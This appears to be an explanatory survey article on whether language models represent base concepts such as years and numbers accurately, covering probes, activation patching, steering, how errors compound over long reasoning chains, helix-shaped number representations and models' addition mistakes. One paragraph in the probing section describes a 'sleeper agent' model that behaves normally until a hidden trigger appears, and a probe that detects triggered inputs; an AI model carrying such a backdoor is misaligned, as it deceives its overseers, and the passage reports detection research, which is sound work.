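# How reliably language models represent basic concepts, and what that means for long chains of reasoning

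## What it means for a chain of reasoning to rest on a learned concept

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train it by having it predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing and adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, after each prediction. Whatever information the model has about countries, numbers or true statements comes from this training, not from lists or tables that developers entered. A representation, as the term is used here, is a pattern of numbers inside the model that carries information about some item or property, such as the value of a number or the location of a city on a map.

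People now give language models tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, and each step depends on information taken as given. For example, to say whether Tower Bridge in London was already open when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, a model needs the two opening years, 1894 and 1932, and has to compare them. It may make a mistake in the comparison, or it may have one of the years wrong, in which case even a correct comparison can give a wrong answer. In this example, the reliability of basic concepts means whether the model represents the years accurately and consistently, and whether it can use them in the comparison.

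### From text to hidden states

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model predicts the next word. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "in" can draw on all four words. A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final token's vector alone, so any information needed to give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one must have reached that vector by then.

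The vector that a model holds at one layer for one position in the text is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of a layer as a sum:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + output of attention + output of the small network

Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Information from an early layer can therefore remain there long after the model has stopped using it, which makes it hard to tell what the model uses.

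A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, the software picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Randomness enters only when the software picks the token, since a forward pass on the same text gives the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences.

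### Two places where a chain can run

A model can do several steps of inference inside a single forward pass, called latent reasoning, in which early layers work out an intermediate result and later layers build on it. A model can also write out its steps as text before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) surveys the evidence on both.

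Latent reasoning is limited by the model's fixed number of layers, which allows only so many operations in sequence during a forward pass. According to theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, cited by Pan and colleagues, a model with this limit cannot solve problems whose necessary sequence of operations grows with the size of the input, such as determining whether a path connects two points in a large network. Writing out the reasoning avoids this limit. The model runs another forward pass after each token, with that token added to the input, so the number of operations it can perform in sequence grows with the length of the text.

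A written chain still rests on internal representations. The upper layers' results reach the lower layers of the next pass only through the token that the software picked. Once the model has written "1894", the next pass has to turn that token back into something that behaves like a year before it can compare it with another year. The text is also an incomplete record of the computation. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved reasoning problems after generating rows of dots instead of written steps, and others in which a model made a mistake in an early step but still reached the right answer without correcting the text. Correct-looking steps are therefore only weak evidence that the model represented the underlying concepts well, and it may have represented them well even when the steps contain errors.

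### What a base concept has to provide

The items that a reasoning step takes as given are its base concepts. The chain is reliable only if each base concept meets three separate requirements.

For a chain of reasoning to rest on a learned concept, the model's representation of that concept has to be accurate. For example, the pattern that stands for the year Tower Bridge opened should correspond to 1894, not 1849. The representation also has to stay the same across contexts, whether the question names the bridge or describes it, and whether the question comes at the start of a conversation or after twenty pages of other text. Finally, later computation has to be able to use the representation. A model might give the right year when asked directly but fail to use it in a comparison.

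None of these guarantees the others. A representation can be consistent but wrong, or right in one wording and wrong in another. Herrmann and Levinstein, working from philosophy, propose a similar list of criteria for when an internal representation of truth counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy and use apply directly to concepts such as years or countries, while coherence and uniformity both concern whether the representation is consistent across cases. They also hold that a representation can meet each criterion to different degrees, which seems right for base concepts generally. A model may represent years precisely enough to order two bridges that opened 38 years apart, but not two that opened in consecutive years.

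Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern of activity represents a property only if the system uses the information for its task and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The paper rejects the second condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing about a system's successes and failures. It also warns that tying the definition to particular tasks makes it less general. Harding's definition is more convenient for studying long chains of reasoning, because only a pattern that can misrepresent a property can be the source of a wrong conclusion.

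Two kinds of failure follow from this. In a base error, the model represents a concept wrongly or unstably before any inference step uses it. In a step error, an inference step goes wrong although the model represented the starting concepts correctly. The distinction is not always sharp. For example, if the model represents the right year, but only in a later layer than the ones that would use it, the failure counts as a step error, even though representing the year earlier would prevent it.

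### Probes: reading a concept out

The most common way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads a property from hidden states. To look for opening years, a researcher would run the names of several hundred bridges and towers through a model, store the hidden state at the end of each name, and fit a formula of the form

predicted year = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b. If the formula then predicts the years of structures that played no part in the fitting, the hidden states contain information about when things opened. For yes-or-no properties the usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.

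A probe can score well even if the model doesn't represent the property being tested. The probe may have found a correlate, such as building material instead of age, since stone structures tend to be older than steel ones. A flexible enough probe may also work out the property itself from other information. One check, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the model. A bad score is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the information in a form too complicated for that probe.

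Sometimes a concept only needs to be readable by a probe. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. A simple probe built from unrelated pairs of yes and no answers identified the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. The suggested reason is that triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. That is good enough for an alarm, but it also means that a probe can sort examples almost perfectly without measuring what its label names. This problem is central to the dispute over what truth probes measure.

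The larger gap is between information that can be read from a model's hidden states and information that the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied this gap in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained tiny two-layer models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where closing a bracket correctly requires finding the most recent one still open. A probe could estimate the nesting depth at the current position from the hidden states, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. But removing the direction that carried depth did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

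So depth could be read at that place in the model, but the model could do without it there. However, further tests by Sharma and colleagues indicate that depth and distance help determine where the second layer attends. The finding that depth was dispensable may also partly reflect the setup, since the models have only two layers with one attention unit each and the task rewards finding a single matching item. But a similar result appears in a pre-trained language model. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied sequences generated by a process with an unseen state, which a model must keep estimating to predict well. In the setting that required long memory, a probe could already read the estimate well in the earliest layers, but replacing the model's whole hidden state there failed to steer the output. The same replacement worked in other layers. A plausible reason is that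 the model can rebuild the estimate later from other positions in the text.

### Patching and steering: changing a concept

That replacement is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's internal activity during one run with activity stored from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. For the bridges, one would run "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in the year", store the hidden state at the end of the bridge's name in some middle layer, and insert it at the same place during a run of "Tower Bridge opened in the year". The effect is the change in a score, such as the log-probability of "1894" minus that of "1932". If the answer changes to 1932, the inserted state carries something the model relies on.

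Swapping a whole hidden state doesn't show which information in it the model uses. The hidden state for the Sydney bridge presumably also contains the bridge's city, country and material, and the model might look up the year only later, from the bridge's identity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, swapping hidden states in the middle layers flipped the model's count, although probes could read little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but swapping changed nothing. A much better test of whether the model uses the year itself is to swap only the direction that a probe has found and leave the rest of the state alone.

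A swap that has no effect doesn't show that the model ignores the swapped information, since the model may be using a second copy elsewhere. Results also depend on seemingly minor choices of method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the score or the way the corrupted input is produced could change the conclusions about which parts of a model matter.

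In steering, a related intervention, a researcher takes the average hidden state over one set of inputs, subtracts the average over a contrasting set, and adds a multiple of the difference to the hidden states while the model runs. If adding a "past tense" vector makes the model write in the past tense, the vector's direction has a causal influence on tense. This doesn't show that the direction is the model's own representation of tense, or that it represents only tense.

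Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested that inference in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each entry ("feature") will stand for one concept. By the usual correlational measures, most features responded to a single concept, although a concept typically spread over several features.

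The researchers then tested steering. For each value of each concept, they took the autoencoder feature that correlated with it best, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed. The intended concept changed as expected, but many others changed too. The selectivity score divides the effect on the target by the summed effects on the values of all other concepts. Across three kinds of autoencoder and two models, it averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. Because the sum covers seven to nine other values, any single side effect could still be much smaller than the intended one.

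Steering two features at once gave almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every reported case, so the features hardly interfered with one another. Two features can thus act without interacting while each still affects several concepts.

These results come from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, on sentences from an artificial grammar. The interventions changed autoencoder features rather than difference-of-averages vectors, and five times the highest training value is a large enough change that it may take the model out of distribution, into states unlike those that occurred in training. Still, the experiment had clean labels and few concepts, which ought to have made selective control easy. A successful steering experiment on its own therefore shows only that a direction influences a concept, and a researcher has to measure other concepts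 too before claiming that the direction controls just that one.

### Consistency tests: comparing answers

A consistency test checks whether a model's answers agree where they must, either logically or in meaning, without examining the model's internals. For example, if a model answers yes both when asked whether Tower Bridge opened before the Sydney Harbour Bridge and when asked whether the Sydney bridge opened first, at least one answer is wrong.

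When a model's answers to two wordings of the same question conflict, the test doesn't show which error caused the conflict. The model may have retrieved different years for the two wordings (a base error), compared the same years correctly once and incorrectly once (a step error), or misread one of the questions. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are true either, since a model that wrongly dates Tower Bridge to 1849 every time will pass.

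It is possible to run the same kind of check on internal findings. Barez and colleagues propose a score for whether an intervention has the same effect when researchers reword the input. For each original input it takes

1 − (variance of the effect across rewordings) / (mean squared effect)

and averages the result over inputs. If patching shifts the score by 2 in every wording, the result is 1. Shifts of 3 and 1 give 0.8, and shifts of +2 and −2 give 0. A component with a large average effect and a poor consistency score may be doing its job only for certain phrasings.

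Probing and patching require access to a model's hidden states, which outside researchers can usually get only from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the internal evidence comes from such models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far it holds for the strongest commercial systems. A consistency test needs only a model's answers, so anyone with access to the model can run it.

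### How step errors add up

How much do small errors matter over a long chain? The simplest calculation assumes that every step fails with the same probability e, that the failures are independent, and that nothing ever puts a mistake right. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance that every step is correct is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance falls below one half after 69 steps. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) traces the argument to an informal version by Yann LeCun and a more formal one by Dziri and colleagues, both from 2023.

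When the number of steps grows quickly with the size of a problem, the chance of success falls sharply. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. The paper explicitly assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every move. At an error rate of 5% per move, the formula gives about 70% success for three disks, 20% for five and 0.15% for seven.

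Each assumption is open to challenge. Take repair first. Suppose that a step which starts from a wrong state puts it right with probability r. If p is the chance that the current state is correct, the chance after one more step is

(1 − e)p + r(1 − p)

The first term covers correct states that stay correct, and the second covers wrong states that the step corrects. The chance stops changing when this expression equals p, which happens at p = r/(r + e). For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 0.91. If the chain starts out correct, the chance is down to 0.92 after 20 steps and is still 0.91 after a thousand. Even a one in ten chance of correcting an error at each step therefore keeps the chance of being right from falling toward zero. The first formula gives the chance that no error ever occurred, while the second gives the chance that the current state is right, which is what matters for something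 like a running total.

Then there is the uniform error rate. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens in a text are nearly determined by what precedes them and that only a few "key" tokens carry real risk. With k key tokens among n, the chance of success becomes

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two groups. If 9 tokens in 100 are key, each fails 5% of the time and the rest never fail, the result is about 0.63, well above the 0.37 of the simple formula despite the higher error rate. The paper is a synthesis of other people's findings, and it concedes that nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark. As an objection to treating every token alike it is persuasive; as a forecast of how reliability declines it is untested.

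The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, and correcting it can move the estimate in the opposite direction. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that after one error, the model conditions all later tokens on text that contains the error, which shifts its predictions. One mistake then makes the next more likely, and experiments on long runs of simple steps have measured such dependence.

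### Errors that every attempt repeats

If mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, there is a cheap remedy: run the model several times and take the majority answer. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each attempt is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Five attempts give a correct majority when three, four or five of them are right:

0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

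According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the original work on this method reported a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

This calculation doesn't hold for a base error. Repeated sampling varies the tokens the model picks, but every attempt starts from the same prompt, and the forward pass over that prompt produces the same hidden states each time. If those states place Tower Bridge in the wrong century, all five attempts start with that error. When the premise determines the answer, they are all wrong, however carefully each one reasons. Suppose this happens on one question in ten, and on the other nine each attempt is right 70% of the time, as before. A majority vote of five is then right about 75% of the time (0.9 × 0.84), and adding more votes can't raise that above 90%. If the wrong premise instead leaves each attempt with a 30% chance of being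 right, a majority vote of five lowers accuracy on those questions to 16%.

Errors that come from a faulty representation are also harder to repair. A later step can catch a slip in subtraction by redoing the subtraction, but it can catch a wrong year only if the right year is available from somewhere. A model that checks its work against the same faulty representation will confirm the mistake. For these errors r is close to zero, so the plateau r/(r + e) is too, however high r is for slips in the reasoning.

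Some base errors are easier to correct than others. If a concept is unstable, so that the model has the right year under one wording and a wrong one under another, rewording the question changes the hidden states, and a vote across wordings may help where a vote across samples did not. If the representation is wrong in the same way under every wording, correcting it takes outside information, such as a reference work or further training. It is hard to know beforehand which kind of error a model has. Arbuzov and colleagues draw a similar distinction between gaps in knowledge, which recur in every sample, and slips in reasoning, which do not. They admit that they have no quantitative way to tell the two apart before trying a vote and seeing whether it helps.

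## How models store the value of a number

Numbers are a good place to look for base errors because each number has an exact value, so a representation of 47 that could equally stand for 48 is wrong. They also occur in almost every long chain of reasoning, as years, prices, counts and positions in a list.

A language model receives a number as tokens rather than as a quantity. In the Llama 3 models, for example, every integer from 0 to 999 is a single token with its own embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. The design doesn't place the embedding of 47 near that of 48, so any order among the embeddings comes from training on text. In most of the open models that researchers have examined, the embeddings vary in waves as the numbers increase.

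### Identifying a number with waves

Imagine a dial with ten marks and a hand that moves forward one mark with each step in counting. After ten steps the hand is back at the start, so its position shows the last digit of a number and nothing more. On a second dial with a hundred marks, the hand takes a hundred steps to go round. For a number a and a dial with T marks, two values fix the position of the hand:

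cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

As a increases, each value rises and falls in a wave that repeats every T steps, which is why T is called the period. For the number 47, four dials give the following positions:

| Period | Position | Angle | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | The number is odd |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | The last digit is 2 or 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | The last digit is 7 |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | The number is 47, if the reading is exact |

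The dial with period 100 could identify any number from 0 to 99 by itself (larger numbers need longer periods), but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise can make one read as another. On the dial with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart. Suppose noise moves the reading on the period-100 dial from 47 to 50. The period-10 dial still shows a last digit of 7, and the nearest number to 50 that ends in 7 is 47. Together, the two dials still give the right number when the period-100 dial is off by as much as 4 in either direction.

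A model could also store numbers along a straight line, with larger numbers further along. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) estimated how well addition would work that way in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They fitted a line to its representations of the numbers 0 to 99 and added two numbers by adding their positions on the line. The line fit closely (R² = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right. Even with that fit, the typical error is about 1.6 for each number, and an error of more than 0.5 gives the wrong integer.

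### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark went on to study how models add. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer, they found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, along with a component that rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. A circular motion combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they described the hidden state for a number a as

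h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

with the four periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The bracket holds nine values, and the fitted matrix C translates them into the thousands of values in a hidden state.

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers used activation patching. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the hidden state at that number with the one the helix formula gives for the right number. In the layer where this worked best, it raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, while the model's real hidden state for the right number raised it by 8.34. A nine-value summary that doesn't assume any waves raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. When the researchers fitted the helix to numbers in shuffled order, the effect disappeared. The inserted vector contains only the formula's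 encoding of the number's value, so these results are strong evidence that the model uses the helix.

On a dial, adding means turning the hand. To work out 47 + 25, the hand on the dial with period 10 starts at 7 and moves forward 5 marks, past the top to 2. On the dial with period 100, it moves from 47 to 72. Carrying a digit is unnecessary because the dial with period 100 already shows the tens. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier research on small networks.

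In GPT-J, attention copies the helices of both numbers to the last position in the text, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. Researchers don't yet know how the model combines the two helices. It may use the identity cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they couldn't find that calculation inside it.

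Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition, fits this account less well. Its representations of the two operands form helices that affect the answer, but a helix for the sum explains less of what happens at the last position, so the model probably uses other methods as well. Nikankin and colleagues have argued that models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb in individual neurons rather than one algorithm. Even in GPT-J, the helix did worse than the nine-value summary on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0 for x, so the model's number representations contain something the helix leaves out.

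When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The model's final scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. Failure to carry does not seem to explain the low answers, since they were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. Errors of 10 in either direction look like step errors, in which the model gets the last digit right but goes wrong when it turns the helix for the sum into an answer.

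### Why earlier probes found imprecise numbers

Earlier, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to estimate the logarithm of a number from a model's hidden states. The estimates rose and fell with the true values but seldom matched them exactly, which suggested that models store only a number's approximate size. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that these errors came from the probes.

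They examined the number embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, with between 1 billion and about 70 billion parameters. A model has exactly one embedding for 42, so it's impossible to train a probe on some examples of 42 and test it on others. The probe has to learn a pattern from some numbers and apply it to numbers it has never seen. The researchers split the thousand numbers into 20 groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the others. They compared four probes:

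- The linear probe computes a · x + b from the embedding x and rounds the result.
- The logarithmic probe computes exp(a · x + b) − 1 and rounds the result.
- The binary probe compares the embedding with a table that lists every number's binary digits.
- The sine probe compares the embedding with a table of sine and cosine values for every number.

The binary and sine probes learn to translate both the embedding and the table into a common form, then select the number that matches best. Because the table encodes how every number relates to the others, the probe can identify 42 without having been trained on it.

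The sine probe did best on nearly every model and was close to perfect on most of them. In Llama 3 1B it misread only four of the thousand tokens (0, 4, 977 and 999). It got nothing right on random vectors or on embeddings in shuffled order, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain its success. A linear probe can use only the part of the embedding that rises steadily with the number, and as the GPT-J example shows, even a line that fits very well is too coarse to identify an exact integer. The errors of the earlier probes were therefore due more to the limits of the probes than to those of the models.

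### Whether misread numbers lead to wrong sums

A model should make more mistakes in sums that contain a number it embeds poorly. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this by giving the models addition problems with operands from 1 to 499 and counting how many of the wrong answers involved an operand that the sine probe had misread.

| Model | Wrong sums | Share of wrong sums with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|
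| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% |

The OLMo figures mean little unless we know how often sums in general contain a misread number. If the probe misread 23% of the operands, about 41% of all pairs would contain at least one misread operand by chance (1 − 0.77² ≈ 0.41). The paper doesn't give this baseline. It notes that the shares tend to be higher in models whose embeddings the probe reads less well, which chance would also produce.

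For Llama 3 1B the baseline is easy to work out. Of its four misread tokens, only 4 lies between 1 and 499, and the share of pairs that contain a 4 is

1 − (498/499)² ≈ 0.4%

Sums that include the number 4 made up 4.61% of the wrong sums, more than eleven times their share of all sums. Given the overall error rate of 2.58%, the model must get about 30% of the sums with a 4 wrong, compared with about 2.5% of the others. The misread embedding therefore seems to be linked to the errors, although the evidence covers only the number 4. If sums with other one-digit numbers fail just as often, the misread embedding isn't the explanation.

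The link does not appear in subtraction. The operands ranged from 1 to 999, so about 0.6% of all pairs contain at least one of 4, 977 and 999. Among the wrong subtractions, the share was 0.39%, slightly below chance.

The researchers then adjusted the four embeddings of Llama 3 1B until the probe read them correctly, leaving the probe and the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions with one of the four numbers as an operand or as the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. Some of the wrong answers were therefore probably base errors, since correcting the embeddings alone removed them. But most of the errors remained, and the researchers describe the scale of the experiment as anecdotal. They also don't report how similar adjustments to the embeddings of four other numbers affect the error rate.

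Even if the link in addition is real, it explains few of Llama 3 1B's mistakes. More than 95% of its wrong sums contain only numbers that the probe reads correctly, so most of its errors must arise later, in the calculation.

OLMo 2 32B doesn't fit the pattern. Its embeddings show little regularity, and the sine probe reads them poorly, but the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any other OLMo or Llama model in the comparison. A model can therefore add well without wave-like embeddings. OLMo 2 32B may store values in a form nobody has yet described, or assemble them in the first few layers from irregular embeddings.

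### Across models, layers and ordinary text

A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, but later hidden states depend on the surrounding text. A model could therefore represent a number's value clearly in the first layer and distort it in later ones. Several of the same researchers followed numbers through the whole model in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025).

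They first compared embeddings across eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For each pair of models, they checked whether numbers that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Agreement was consistently higher for numbers than for a random sample of a thousand other tokens. The models also had the same 63 strongest wave frequencies, although the researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number at which agreement was perfect.

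The researchers designed a new probe for the hidden states in which every component is a single sine wave, and training sets its frequency, height and starting point. They tested it in six models on numbers left out of its training, which appeared in recipes, legal documents, medical codes and mathematical word problems. In most layers it identified more than 90% of the numbers exactly. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. The researchers also trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the remaining layer. Its accuracy was close to 100% when that was an intermediate layer. The representation of a number thus stays nearly the same as it passes through the model, mainly because layers add to the hidden state.

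The results across contexts are more mixed. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but one trained on the artificial prompts did badly on ordinary text. Because the first probe worked in both settings, the model must have a common representation of numbers. The second probe presumably relied on features that occur only in the artificial prompts. Much of the earlier research on numbers used artificial prompts, so its results may not hold for ordinary text.

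Longer numbers take up several tokens, which the model has to combine. Llama 3 models, for example, split 12345678 into 123, 456 and 78. Štefánik and colleagues tried to read the earlier tokens of such numbers in news articles from the hidden state at the last token. They recovered the second-to-last token 99% of the time. In numbers of more than three tokens, accuracy dropped quickly with distance and was close to zero for the fifth token back. No single hidden state contains the whole value of a very long number, but attention can still fetch the earlier tokens from their own positions in the text.

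The probe can also follow the answer to a calculation as it forms. In Llama 3.2 3B, it could read the correct result in at least one layer for 26.3% of the multiplications and 56.8% of the subtractions that the model got wrong. Some of these successes may be luck, because the probe was tried on every layer and only had to succeed on one. But the same study found layers where a correct result often became unreadable. Removing one of these layers raised the model's accuracy in multiplication from 90.4% to 92.9%, although removing either of two others didn't help.

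Finally, the researchers took calculations that a model had got wrong and moved its hidden states toward the ideal wave pattern for the correct answer. Depending on the layer, this corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. They had to know the correct answer to do this, and they chose the adjustment strength that worked best in each layer. The experiment therefore shows that later layers use the wave pattern to produce the answer, but not that sharper waves alone would make a model calculate better.

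Štefánik and colleagues call the wave representation almost universal. Because of hardware limits, they did not study models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception.

### Comparing 9.8 and 9.11

In the best-known mistake with numbers, several language models have said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. After the 9 and the decimal point, 9.8 continues with the token 8 and 9.11 with the token 11. The models probably represent both 8 and 11 accurately as integers. But here the 8 stands for eight tenths and the 11 for eleven hundredths, so a model that compares them as integers gets the wrong answer.

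In some kinds of text, such as software version numbers, 9.11 comes after 9.8. In 2024, Meng and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, studied why Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. They used *Monitor*, a tool that describes what activates individual neurons, and found active neurons connected with Bible verses and with the attacks of September 11. When they switched such neurons off, the model answered correctly. The model may therefore have been treating the numbers partly as chapter and verse or as dates.

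Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same question in the instruction-tuned version of the same model and found that the answer depends on the prompt's format. The model was right when the question was in plain text followed by "Answer:", but wrong when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and nearly always wrong in the chat format. Each layer of this model computes attention in 32 parallel units called heads. Copying layer 10's attention patterns from the successful prompt into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying them in the other direction produced the mistake. According to Sandoval, any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough to correct the answer, while the odd-numbered heads had no effect.

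There are good reasons to be careful with these results. Sandoval reports a thousand trials for each format, but ran them at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. A thousand runs of one prompt are practically the same run repeated, and they don't show how the model handles other questions. The appendix presents the Q&A prompt as the one that works, which contradicts the main text. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so a strict division between even and odd ones would be very surprising, and other researchers would need to reproduce it. Sandoval tried five pairs of decimals. Only two produced the mistake in the Q&A format, and the repair worked for one of those two.

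The dependence on format still shows that tokenization can't fully explain the mistake, though it makes the mistake possible. The two numbers had the same tokens in the prompts that failed and in the one that worked. The model also compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats, although these numbers split into tokens in the same way as 9.8 and 9.11. It is harder to tell whether this is a base error or a step error. The format may change how the model represents the value of 9.11, or it may leave the value intact and disrupt the comparison, and copying attention patterns doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

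It is uncertain whether the strongest current models still judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of research on basic number skills, states that state-of-the-art models frequently do, and attributes the error to tokenization. The survey's own tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 cover decimal comparison as a category and don't single out this pair. Claude Opus 4.6 remained at least 90% accurate on much longer decimals than the other two models did. It seems unlikely that this model, at least, is generally unable to compare short decimals, but a high average could hide failures on pairs in which the shorter decimal is the larger number.

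Ni also tested Gemini 3 with minimal and high amounts of reasoning before it answered. On numbers longer than the benchmark's standard range, more reasoning raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on tasks such as arithmetic, but by only 9 points on tasks such as comparing numbers and converting between formats. Ni concludes that reasoning helps a model carry out a procedure but can't change how it represents the numbers it starts from. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because accuracy on comparison and conversion was already higher and had less room to improve. A model that reasons in writing can also rewrite 9.8 as 9.80 before comparing it with 9.11, so that both numbers have two decimal places.

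## Adding long numbers

Long sums make it easier to tell base errors from step errors. Each number consists of digits or short groups of digits, and most open models encode these almost exactly in wave-like patterns. Addition repeats one simple operation in every column. If a model adds short numbers well and long ones badly, it probably represents the digits correctly but makes mistakes when combining them.

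*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, measured how models' accuracy at addition changes with the length of the numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model to write just the answer. They accepted a response if any number in it was the correct sum. Every model that couldn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most were already wrong noticeably often at 20 digits.

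### Misaligned numbers and wrong carries

Two kinds of mistake were especially common. Both can occur in the same sum:

| | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 314159 + 271828 | 585987 |
| Misaligned by one place | 3141590 + 271828 | 3413418 |
| Wrong carry from the hundreds column | 314159 + 271828 | 586987 |

In the misaligned sum, the model adds as if the first number had an extra zero at the end, so it adds digits from the wrong columns. In the sum with the wrong carry, the hundreds column adds up to 9, but the model still carries a 1 to the thousands. A model can also drop the carry from a column that adds up to exactly 10. Bie and colleagues call both carry mistakes "close carry errors", because the column total is at or just below 10, where carrying begins.

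Misalignment and close carries together explain 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Carry errors were more common than misalignment in Claude Opus 4.1, but less common in the other two models. An error counted as misalignment only if the first six digits of the answer matched the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 times.

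A misaligned sum is wrong in almost every digit, while a carry error usually changes only one. But if that digit is near the front of a 50-digit number, the carry error can change the sum's value as much as any other error.

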